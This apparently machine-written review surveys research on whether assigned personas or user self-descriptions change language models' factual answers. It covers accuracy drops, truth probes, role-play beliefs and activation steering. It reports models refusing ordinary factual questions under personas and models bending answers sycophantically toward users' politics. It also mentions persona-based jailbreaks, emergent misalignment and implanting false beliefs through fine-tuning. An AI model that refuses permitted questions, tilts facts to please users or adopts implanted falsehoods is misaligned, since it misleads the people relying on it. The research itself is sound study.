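# Training models to give the same factual judgment regardless of who they are told to be

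## What does it mean for a judgment not to depend on the persona?

People who build products or experiments on a large language model often give it an identity, called a persona, such as a teacher, a hiring manager, a five-year-old, or an activist for a political party. The persona usually goes in the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. It is meant to change how the model talks, but it can also change the model's answers to simple factual questions.

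Persona invariance means that a model's factual judgment stays the same whichever persona it is given, and when it is given none. Researchers have tried to train models to have this property by pairing many personas with the same correct answer, by rewarding correct answers under many personas, and by teaching the model to answer as it would without a persona. But few experiments both train and test factual answers under assigned personas. Much of the evidence comes from related problems, especially models deferring to opinions the user has stated, so it matters which problem each result is about.

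### One question asked four times

Suppose a model is asked whether the Moon makes its own light. With no persona, a good model answers that it doesn't, and that moonlight is reflected sunlight. As a physicist, it might add that the Moon reflects only about an eighth of the light that reaches it. As a five-year-old, it might say no, the Sun shines on it, like a torch on a ball. As a party activist, it might say no and then compare the Moon to the leader of the other party.

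The four answers differ in tone, vocabulary, length and choice of example, which is acceptable, and all give the same verdict, "no". In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for a related case, in which users describe themselves before asking a question. They hold that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user but should not change the factual content.

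A model playing the five-year-old might say that the Moon is a big lamp. Real five-year-olds say such things, so this is arguably the better performance, but it is false and could mislead a child whose parent set up the persona to explain the night sky. Persona fidelity means how well a model keeps to the voice, character and values of its persona. A model can keep all of these while giving a true answer, but it can't also keep a child's ignorance. Some prompts ask for that ignorance. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested four wordings from earlier work, ranging from the persona's name alone, through "You are" plus the name, to an instruction that responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Under that last wording, calling the Moon a lamp looks more like following the instruction than making an error, so an experiment that uses it doesn't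 measure quite the same thing as one that says only "You are a five-year-old".

Content and presentation are also hard to separate when an answer has to select among many facts. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a benchmark that compares the answers models give to users from different demographic groups, found that the answers differed mostly in emphasis. Many models kept a stable core of named people, places and organisations but changed the framing and the choice of facts around it. A definition based on verdicts would miss cases where a model could leave out an inconvenient fact for one audience and still reach the same verdict for all of them.

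### The definition

Let X be a set of questions, each with one right answer that does not depend on who gives it, and let P be a set of personas. Write J(x, p) for the model's verdict on question x under persona p, and J(x) for its verdict with no persona. The model is persona-invariant on X and P if

J(x, p) = J(x) for every x in X and every p in P.

Agreement among personas is not enough to meet the condition, because the right-hand side is the model's judgment without a persona. A model that answered "yes" under every persona and "no" without one would fail it.

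Refusals need a rule. A model that names the right river by default and, under a persona, says it cannot help has changed its verdict, even though it has asserted nothing false. This is a common way to fail, at least when the cue is the user's description of themselves. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 examples in which an unrelated self-description had changed whether the answer was correct, and in 868 of them they found the model professing not to know. One user introduced themselves as a skilled safecracker and asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli. The model declined to assist with illegal activities. (It is Greece.)

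Most models sample their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. To avoid counting this noise as a persona effect, the definition has to compare probabilities rather than single answers. A judgment doesn't depend on a persona p if the model is as likely to give each possible verdict under p as it is with no persona.

Even J(x) reflects a persona. Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats that assistant as the model's default persona. "No persona" therefore means only that the prompt doesn't assign one. Some experimenters hedge by using more than one baseline. Guerra-Solano and Li, for example, include both an empty persona and "a human" among their 41 personas. There is a practical case for using the default as the reference point, since developers have put the most work into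 it, but the definition doesn't guarantee that its answers are right.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

A model's verdicts are invariant if they agree with one another across personas, and accurate if they match the truth. These two properties can combine in four ways for the Moon question, where the right verdict is "no".

| | Same verdict under every persona | Verdict changes with the persona |
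|---|---|---|
| Right with no persona | "No" every time | "No" by default, "yes" as a five-year-old |
| Wrong with no persona | "Yes" every time | "Yes" by default, "no" as a physicist |

The model at the bottom left satisfies the definition because it gives the same answer under every persona, but that answer is always wrong. The model at the bottom right is wrong by default and correct under only one persona, so training that pulled every persona towards the default would remove its only correct answer.

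A model's accuracy under two personas limits how often its verdicts can differ, but the limits can be wide. Let a and b be its accuracy under each persona on the same questions. The verdicts must differ on at least |a − b| of the questions, because they differ whenever one is right and the other is wrong. They can differ on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), because two right answers to the same question agree. So a model that scores 90% as a carpenter and 90% as a lawyer may give different verdicts on anywhere from none to a fifth of the questions. At 50% each, it may differ on anywhere from none to all of them. Guerra-Solano and Li point out more generally that identical accuracy can hide large differences in which questions a model gets right, so they score accuracy and these differences separately.

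Researchers disagree about how this definition should treat expert personas. Guerra-Solano and Li hold that a demographic persona, such as "a Hispanic person", should not change answers to maths questions, but that a persona matched to the task, such as a biologist on biology questions, should always bring an advantage. Strict invariance rules out that advantage, but it seems the better ideal. Telling a model "You are a biologist" doesn't teach it any biology, so if its answer improves, it already had the knowledge and failed to use it by default. The fault is then in J(x), which should be improved. Someone who needs the right answer now would still be sensible to use the biologist persona.

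### Three cues that are easy to confuse

Prompts can carry at least three kinds of information that ought to leave a factual verdict alone:

- a persona given to the model ("You are a carpenter");
- an identity the user discloses ("I am a carpenter");
- an opinion the user states ("I'm fairly sure the Moon makes its own light").

An assigned persona, the user's identity and the user's opinion should each leave the model's judgment unchanged, but for different reasons. The persona is an instruction about how to speak and contains no evidence about the question. The user's identity contains none either, though it may help the model pitch its explanation. The user's opinion does bear on the question, and the user might attach a reason worth weighing. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's view against the evidence, is most naturally a response to the opinion, but identity alone can trigger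 it if the model guesses what such a person would like to hear. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in language models, tests "You are" prompts as a way of steering the model and "I am" prompts as a trigger for sycophancy. Users may supply "I am" information without meaning to, since custom instructions and saved memories can carry personal details into a conversation about something else.

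Models sometimes confuse a user's description of themselves ("I am") with a persona assigned to the model ("You are"). In an example from Akpinar and colleagues, a user who said they were an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, a gorge in Europe. Without the self-description, the model had correctly answered the Danube. With it, the model replied that "as an orthodontist providing career guidance" it knew about dentistry, and didn't name a river. This kind of mistake was rare; the researchers counted it in 35 of their 2,000 examples.

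Results about one cue may not carry over to another. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models news items on policy dilemmas, with or without a description of the user's political type and with or without a first-person opinion. A panel of three models, two of them also among the 13, scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). For each cue, the researchers measured how much further right the replies scored when the cue was right-leaning than when it was left-leaning. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gap was 10.3 points for stated opinions and 4.6 for identities. For Kimi-K2.5, it was 15.8 for identities but −5.2 for stated opinions, meaning that the model moved away from the user's opinion. Overall, models that moved more toward the user on one cue tended to do so less on the other (a rank correlation of −0.76).

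For five of the models, the team also assigned political personas through the system prompt. The persona accounted for up to a quarter of the variation in the positions a model took, but did little to stop the model from adjusting its answers to the user. It accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion moved those answers.

The study used policy questions with no single right answer and tested only 13 models, so the exact pattern may not hold for facts. The result is still a good reason not to assume that fixing one of the three weaknesses in a model also fixes the other two. It also shows why the wording of a cue matters more than its place in the prompt. Fu and colleagues put the description of the user in the system prompt, where personas usually go, but it still described the user. When they swapped the two cues' places in the prompt for two models,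 both cues still had significant effects.

### When the persona may change the answer

The definition covers only questions whose right answer is the same no matter who gives it. Four kinds of cases fall outside it, or seem to.

Fiction is the most familiar case in which a speaker's lines need not express their own judgments. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two people playing Dungeons and Dragons. One of them, Roberta, plays a Ruthless Queen who thinks life was better before anyone let bards into court. Roberta need not think so herself. She wants to keep the pretence going and enjoy the evening, and she has beliefs about how the Queen would behave. A model playing a villain or a fool is in a comparable position. Its lines are part of a portrayal, and nobody should score them as judgments.

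The hard cases are those where the user wants a portrayal and an answer at once. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with a model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun but asserts the opposite when playing Aristotle. That assertion is right for a stage dialogue but wrong for a pupil using "Aristotle" as an astronomy tutor, and the two system prompts might be identical. The right response depends on whether the user will take the sentence as information about the world. The model has to infer this from context, and it will sometimes infer wrongly.

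Reports of what a group believes should usually stay the same across personas too. Asked what Aristotle thought about the Earth, a model should reply that he placed it motionless at the centre, whether it is speaking as a physicist, as a child or as itself, because that report is true even though Aristotle's belief was false. A problem arises only when the model is asked "does the Earth move?" and, because of its persona, answers "what would Aristotle say?" instead without telling anyone.

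The requirement that a judgment not depend on the persona doesn't cover questions of value. Whether the state should tax inheritance has no answer that every informed person must accept, so an activist persona may argue its party's line. But the persona should not change the answer to what share of estates paid the tax last year, even within the same speech. Separating the two kinds of question takes work. Akpinar and colleagues kept a question only if two automatic classifiers both labeled it objective, which left 809 questions from a set of 1,000 biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe.

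Some personas supply information that the question leaves out. In the United States, a pharmacist can sell melatonin, a sleep aid, off the shelf as a dietary supplement, but in Britain it is a prescription medicine. The right answer to "Can I sell this without a prescription?" therefore depends on the country, which the persona may mention. If the question itself names the country ("Can a pharmacist in Britain sell melatonin without a prescription?"), it has a single right answer, and the model should give the same verdict as a pharmacist, as a poet or with no persona at all. Guerra-Solano and Li do something similar with questions on etiquette around the world. They use versions that name the country, so they can state that no question in their set has a right answer that depends on the persona.

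A general test is to move everything the model learns about the situation from the persona into the question itself, then check whether the right answer still depends on the persona. If it doesn't, any remaining change in the model's verdict is a failure of invariance.

### Prompts, training and reasoning

Four technical terms recur in the work on this problem.

The system prompt reaches the model before the user's first message and generally carries more authority. Companies divide it differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, reserves system messages for OpenAI and gives application builders a separate developer message, which ranks below OpenAI's and above the user's. OpenAI reorganised the document a year later, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its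 Model Spec*, finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Research papers use "system prompt" for both kinds of message. A persona placed there lasts for one conversation and does not change the model itself.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example prompts, each paired with a response to imitate. This adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that those responses become more probable. Sturgeon and colleagues used it to instil personas, with 300 questions and in-character answers for each historical figure. Training for invariance can use the same method with examples in which the persona varies from prompt to prompt but the verdict in the response stays the same.

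In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses instead of copying examples. A scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. For a factual question, the rule can simply check the final answer against a key. Such a rule doesn't measure anything else, including whether a model told to be a five-year-old still sounds like one.

Chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Some of OpenAI's models hide it and show the user at most a summary. A model's chains of thought may differ between two personas and still satisfy the definition, since the verdict is the final answer. But a persona can also change the verdict through the chain of thought. For example, a model can reason sensibly from "a five-year-old would not know this" to the wrong verdict. To compare verdicts, experimenters need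 to find them in the text. Guerra-Solano and Li had the model put the number of its chosen option in square brackets. Half of their question formats asked for an explanation first, and the rest asked for no explanation.

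## How much do personas change models' factual answers?

In 2023, a persona could reduce the number of questions ChatGPT answered correctly by more than a third. The drop is usually much smaller in later models. In most experiments since then, personas have changed average accuracy by a few percentage points, sometimes upwards, or by too little to detect. But averages can hide changes on individual questions, and accuracy still falls sharply for some combinations of model, persona and subject.

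### Demographic personas in 2023

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 personas to ChatGPT-3.5 based on race, gender, religion, disability or political allegiance, such as "a religious person" and "a lifelong Republican". Under each persona, the model answered questions from 24 datasets, most of them from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to chemistry. One dataset concerns moral scenarios, so not every question is factual. The researchers used the persona "Human" as a baseline because its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the model with no persona.

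Scores were over 35% lower with the physically disabled or religious persona than with the human one. These are relative drops, so a fall from 60% to 39% would count as 35%. The drop varied by subject. For the religious persona, it was 69% in college chemistry and 11% in high school world history. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop.

When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the same model answered that the two are unrelated. When given the disabled persona and a maths problem, it often responded with an apology and a claim that, as a physically disabled person, it could not do calculations. Such refusals made up 58% of that persona's errors. They made up less than 11% of errors for personas based on race, gender or politics, so most of those errors were ordinary wrong answers that gave readers no hint that the persona was involved.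 Even on college maths questions that the model attempted as both a Trump supporter and an Obama supporter, it scored 39% lower as the Trump supporter. This figure comes from a single run on at most 99 questions, so it is less reliable than the overall averages.

The wording of the prompts probably made the drops larger. Gupta and colleagues rotated three instructions, all of which told the model to stay true to the persona. One, which Guerra-Solano and Li later reused, told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. The physically disabled persona's average drop was 40% across all three instructions but 53% under the most damaging one.

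Telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human did little to reduce the bias, and the last instruction widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Giving the persona a relevant job, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, did help, but this only works if the person writing the prompt knows which subject will come up.

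The same team ran 12 of the personas on three other models, using one wording. GPT-4-Turbo was the most stable, with significant differences from the human persona for 5 of the 12. Llama-2-70B had significant drops for 10, and the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 had significant drops for all 12. That version did worse than the June version used in the main experiment, so updating a model didn't reliably make it more stable.

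### Do expert personas help?

Many people add a persona to a prompt hoping for better answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works, using 162 roles, including "mother", "lawyer" and "software engineer", on 2,410 MMLU questions with open-weight models from four families. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. Two Qwen2.5 models, with about 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, showed no significant change in accuracy under any role.

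The models' answers still varied with the role. When Zheng and colleagues took the best persona for each question, accuracy rose significantly, so different roles must have got different questions right. With 162 roles to choose from, though, one will often be right by luck. Users also couldn't easily obtain this gain, because the researchers tried several ways of predicting which persona would suit a question, and these often did no better than picking at random.

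Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found slightly more benefit in *Principled Personas*. They gave nine open-weight models more than 21,000 questions, grouped into 27 tasks, with answers a program could check. Expert personas matched or beat the default on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The significant gains came from personas tailored to the individual question, such as an "expert in Minoan civilization" for a question about ancient Crete. Using one expert persona for a whole task, such as an "expert in biology", brought no significant gain on average.

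The same study also tested details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". For each task, it compared the default with the worst of twelve names or the worst of six colours. Depending on the model, the difference was significant on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst case exaggerates the effect of a typical name or colour, but these personas also lowered accuracy in a regression over all of them. Larger models were not significantly more robust.

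In contrast, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model had to give the probability that two dice total at least 3. By default, it correctly counted only one of the 36 outcomes as falling short, giving 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it counted nine.

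Differences in the personas may explain some of this disagreement. Hu and colleagues used experts in broad areas such as STEM or the humanities, some with long descriptions, whereas the most successful personas in Luz de Araujo and colleagues were one line long and matched to the question. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), another comparison on MMLU, reports that the effects also vary across models, subjects and languages. An expert persona seems a poor way to get more accurate answers to exam questions, since the possible gain is small and hard to predict.

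### Recent models

Recent experiments provide more evidence about professional roles on open-ended tasks than on short factual questions. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and four sizes of Qwen3.5. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, then ran each task with and without the role. In one task, the role is a cardiologist and the model has to write a guideline on treating heart failure in an emergency department. Another language model scored the responses against a checklist.

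Adding the role raised the score for correct domain claims by 4.5% of the scale for GPT-5.4 and by 6% to 9% for the Qwen3.5 models, but lowered it by 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ji and colleagues also measured unsupported specifics, such as citations or statistics with no basis in the prompt. They stress that roles increase these, and six of the eight models did get worse, but none by more than 2.5% of the scale. The scoring model didn't look anything up, so both measures reflect how accurate a response seemed and could miss plausible errors.

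There is less evidence on whether demographic personas still lower accuracy as they did in 2023. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested personas such as a 25-year-old Hispanic woman on recent models, including Qwen3-32B. Accuracy under the best-performing personas was within 1.5 percentage points of the baseline. But the task was labelling hate speech, which is partly a matter of opinion, and the result doesn't show whether other personas lowered accuracy. The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiment is probably the work of Guerra-Solano and Li, which includes demographic personas and scores how stable each model's answers are.

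### When the user describes themselves

Akpinar and colleagues described the user instead of giving the model a persona. They put a one-sentence self-description from the user before questions from five factual datasets and tested six models. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee in the relevant field. Others came at random from a large public collection, so a shipbroker might ask about a medical researcher's education. The table shows percentage accuracy on biomedical research questions (PubMedQA) and general trivia (TriviaQA), with no description and with a random one.

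| Model | PubMedQA, none | PubMedQA, random | TriviaQA, none | TriviaQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 18.1 | 87.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 44.1 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 45.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 41.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Claude Sonnet 3, the oldest of the Claude models, lost more than half of its accuracy on the biomedical questions and nearly a third on trivia. The other models barely changed on trivia but lost between 3 and 9 points on the biomedical questions. Models also failed to be robust when the description suited the question, which raised biomedical accuracy for five of the six models, significantly for three.

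All these figures come from runs with a system prompt telling the model it was an objective question-answering assistant. The effects were generally larger without that prompt. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, random descriptions changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22% in relative terms without the system prompt and by 0.3% with it. For Claude Sonnet 3, the prompt only reduced the change from 89% to 58%.

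Some descriptions of the user still made the better model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, much less accurate. Its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the user was described as credulous, for example as someone who believes whatever Wikipedia says, and to 16.0% when the user was described as sceptical. On trivia, neither description lowered its accuracy by more than two points. A hint about the user's attitude may matter most when the model is already unsure of the answer, though the experiment didn't test this.

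Users' education and background can matter as well. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models and found more problems with accuracy, truthfulness and refusals for users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote the questions in the style of different people instead of including an explicit self-description. Adding attributes such as age or education to a persona changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and the worst results often came from personas with less than a high school education. Rewriting can also make a question harder to understand, so those 12 points can't all be attributed to the model reacting to who is asking.

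### Policy stances and attitudes

Several experiments that compare personas with user cues measure a model's stance on policy, so they show how the cues interact but not how often a model gets a fact wrong.

Fu and colleagues used 450 policy dilemmas covering the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Political personas did little to limit a user's influence on the models' answers to these dilemmas, so a developer who assigns a centrist persona should not expect it to protect the model from sycophancy. The persona affected the model's own position most in DeepSeek-V3.1. In o4-mini, it explained only 11% of the variation in stance, less than the user's identity did.

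When users revealed both an identity and an opinion, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Identity sometimes outweighed the stated opinion. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b both moved to the right by nearly 7 points on a 20-point scale, apparently responding to what such a user would normally think and disregarding what this one had said. The models that scored the replies agreed less with one another when both cues were present, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

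One measurement that comes closer to factual content is how often the scoring models flagged replies for presenting one side's facts or arguments and leaving out the other's. They flagged 9% of replies when the prompt revealed nothing about the user, 20% when it gave an identity and 28% when it gave an opinion. A user's politics can affect which facts they are told, even if every stated fact is true.

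*Greener Than Humans?* tests three fairly recent models and compares prompts that give the model a role ("You are") with prompts in which the user claims the role ("I am"). It places each model's answers on two scales from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern about the environment and one for views about it, and measures how far a role moves them. GPT-5.2 moved by 1.28 points on average when given the role and by 0.74 when the user claimed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved less when given the role (1.68) than when the user claimed it (1.93). Both scales measure attitudes. A few of the survey items come close to factual claims, such as whether climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany, but the scores average them with statements about worry and anger.

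### Why would a persona change the answer?

One possible explanation is that language models learn from text written by all sorts of people, so a model told to be one of them may imitate the answer that person would give. In line with this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the persona's level of education, from uneducated to graduate. But each step added only 0.7 percentage points, far less than the real difference between a primary school leaver and a graduate on a physics exam.

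Models playing a character also often use information the character wouldn't have. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes containing information that a character could not hear or understand. When playing these characters, 11 open-weight models used speech the character could not understand 67 points more often than guessing would explain, and speech the character could not hear 72 points more often. Most of these models could still correctly state what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely used information the character lacked, so a model can imitate ignorance but doesn't do so automatically.

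Stereotypes in the training data are a better explanation than faithful imitation for the worst results of 2023. Physical disability is no reason to do worse on a history exam, yet the physically disabled persona in Gupta and colleagues' study lost 64% of its accuracy in high school world history. A model might do that if it had absorbed a false picture of disabled people. *Cognitive Enhancement* similarly suggests that an expert role helps only if the model has an accurate idea of the persona and its field. For user cues, *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political topics. It names political associations in the training data, and later training that rewards responses people like, as possible causes of shifts in stance, but says its design can't isolate the causes.

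A third possibility, suggested by Hu and colleagues, is that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a persona is an instruction. Hu and colleagues found larger drops in MMLU scores with longer personas and in models trained more heavily to follow system prompts. Both findings fit the idea, but neither tests it directly.

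However, a persona can make a model worse at following other instructions. Ji and colleagues attached explicit rules to their tasks, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words, and found that adding a role lowered compliance by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. The role seems to interfere with other instructions, which may also be why telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to stereotype its persona had so little effect.

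None of these three causes explains why a name or a favourite colour should matter. Liking green implies nothing about someone's knowledge of physics, and the prompt doesn't ask the model to do worse. The most likely cause is that almost any change to a prompt can change an answer the model is unsure of. Some effects of more meaningful personas presumably have the same cause, which would fit Zheng and colleagues' difficulty in predicting which role would help.

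Accuracy scores can't separate all these causes. When a model playing a religious person gets a chemistry question wrong, it may have failed to retrieve the right answer, or it may have retrieved the right answer but given a wrong one to fit the role.

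## Does a persona change what the model believes or only what it says?

The answer affects what training has to do. If a persona changes only what the model says, training has to get the model to state the factual judgment it already makes. If the persona changes the judgment itself, the model has no right answer to state, and training has to keep the persona from changing the judgment.

The evidence suggests that a persona in a prompt mostly changes what the model says, while deeper training on a character can change more than what it says. Much of this evidence comes from reading the model's internal state, which is less reliable during role-play.

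### What "believe" can mean

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for how a model internally represents a statement, whether it stands by the statement, and whether it reasons from it. They don't claim that models literally hold beliefs.

They adapted their behavioural tests from earlier work on false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe, for example, that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. A model that believed this should put 450°F into code for a smart oven and should not back down in a debate. When the false fact came from a system prompt, the model used it in tasks like writing the oven code but often abandoned it when challenged. When Slocum and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, it usually kept defending the fact, except when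 the falsehood was among the most blatant. The tests can also give conflicting results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Showing that a model internally separates true statements from false ones bears mainly on accuracy.

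During role-play, we also have to specify whose belief we mean, the model's or the persona's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. This is close to J(x), the verdict with no persona. The question is then whether the model still represents J(x) internally while it says something else.

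### How a truth probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses them to predict whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, developed the version that Sturgeon and colleagues used. It works as follows:

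1. Collect simple statements, some true and some false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland".
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations h at the end, when the model has processed the whole statement.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. Test the probe on other topics, to check that it hasn't just learned something about cities.
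5. Give the model a persona, apply the probe to new statements, and see whether their scores move.

Marks and Tegmark also checked that their probes weren't just detecting likely text. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, even though the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country as the next word. They also found that activations at the end of a statement affect whether the model calls it true. When they copied these activations from a true statement about Toronto into a run on a false one about Chicago, the model became more likely to call the false statement true.

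### Models playing historical figures

Sturgeon and colleagues applied this method to personas with outdated beliefs. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they compared false statements the persona would have believed (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves) with false statements on similar topics that it would have rejected.

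They induced the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge;
- up to 32 in-context examples, which were questions and first-person answers about the person's life that never named the person;
- supervised fine-tuning on in-character answers;
- Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer in-character answers, written by another model from a short description of the character, over its own out-of-character ones, and then fine-tunes it on self-descriptions in character.

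After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the persona 98% of the time, but its internal representation of the persona's false beliefs barely changed. On a scale where 0 is the probe's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, the score for those beliefs rose by 0.05, to 0.43. True statements the persona would have accepted scored 0.86. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the score for the false beliefs rose by 0.04.

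Under every method, the persona had a selective effect. The falsehoods it would have believed kept higher scores, relative to where they started, than those it would have rejected. On Llama, the gap was 0.46 with 32 examples, 0.56 after character training, 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning. These gaps, which are not on the scale from 0 to 1, don't mean that the model came to represent the persona's errors as true. At layer 30 of the network, a system prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including true ones. The scores fell by 0.91 for the persona's errors and by 1.88 for the falsehoods it would have rejected.

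Part of the gap appears even without the right persona. At the same layer, the gap was 0.88 with 32 examples about the right person, 0.67 with examples about other people, and about 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. This fits the finding in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) that even context irrelevant to a statement's truth can shift a probe's output.

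To test behaviour, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote one of the persona's false beliefs into the conversation as the model's own reply. The user then answered, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, the user asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

| | Llama 70B, fine-tuned | Llama 70B, character training | Qwen 8B, fine-tuned | Qwen 8B, character training |
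|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the false claim | 14.2% | 62.3% | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| Reasons from the false claim | 34.5% | 70.1% | 26.4% | 53.8% |

The low rates after fine-tuning don't just reflect a habit of giving in, because 65% of the time the models defended true statements that their persona would have accepted. The models also often retracted a false claim while staying in character, so correcting a persona's facts need not destroy the persona.

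Character training seems to have a deeper effect on what the model believes. After this training, Llama denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The size of the internal change is uncertain, though, because the training also alters the direction in the activations that separates true from false. Falsehoods the persona would have believed moved towards true by 0.04 more than falsehoods it would have rejected when measured with the original probe, by 0.20 more with a retrained probe, and by 0.39 more with the original direction and a recalibrated scale.

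A high defend rate doesn't prove belief either. The researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow data such as bad medical advice. These models defended false claims at high rates even on neutral facts, where their probe scores had hardly moved. Some of the character-trained models' firmness may also come from a general reluctance to retract claims. The character-trained Llama models defended 13.5% of the falsehoods their persona would have rejected, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning.

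### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model has moved from its default persona. The researchers gave three models 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 prompts for each role. They computed one vector per role by averaging the activations over the answers in which the model played that role, and did the same for the default assistant. The assistant axis is the default vector minus the average of the vectors for roles the model fully adopted. It largely matches the main direction along which the roles differ.

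Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the model towards or away from the assistant, which changes how the model describes itself. In the role of an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally said that Alibaba had developed it when a user asked where it came from. When pushed away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

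São Paulo is a wrong answer to a factual question, but the researchers didn't apply a truth probe, so we don't know whether the model represented it as false. They also report no test of whether accuracy on other facts changes along the axis. They ran general-knowledge and maths benchmarks only to check whether activation capping, which stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant end, made the model less capable. Capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get around safety training) by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance. Whether capping would also correct factual errors made in character remains untested.

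### Does a truth probe still work during role-play?

Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe on plain text but applied it to chat-formatted text, so they checked whether it still worked there. At the layers they mainly relied on, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time on Llama and 99% of the time on Qwen. At layers 24 to 30 of Llama, it did no better than chance, which casts doubt on the layer-30 figures above. The check also didn't include a persona.

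Von Klinski and colleagues tested this directly by giving three models 15 personas that deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how some of their probes did on Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and a lower score means the probe tends to rank the incorrect answer higher.

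| What the probe learned from | Correct answer as assistant, wrong one in character | Both answers under the persona prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
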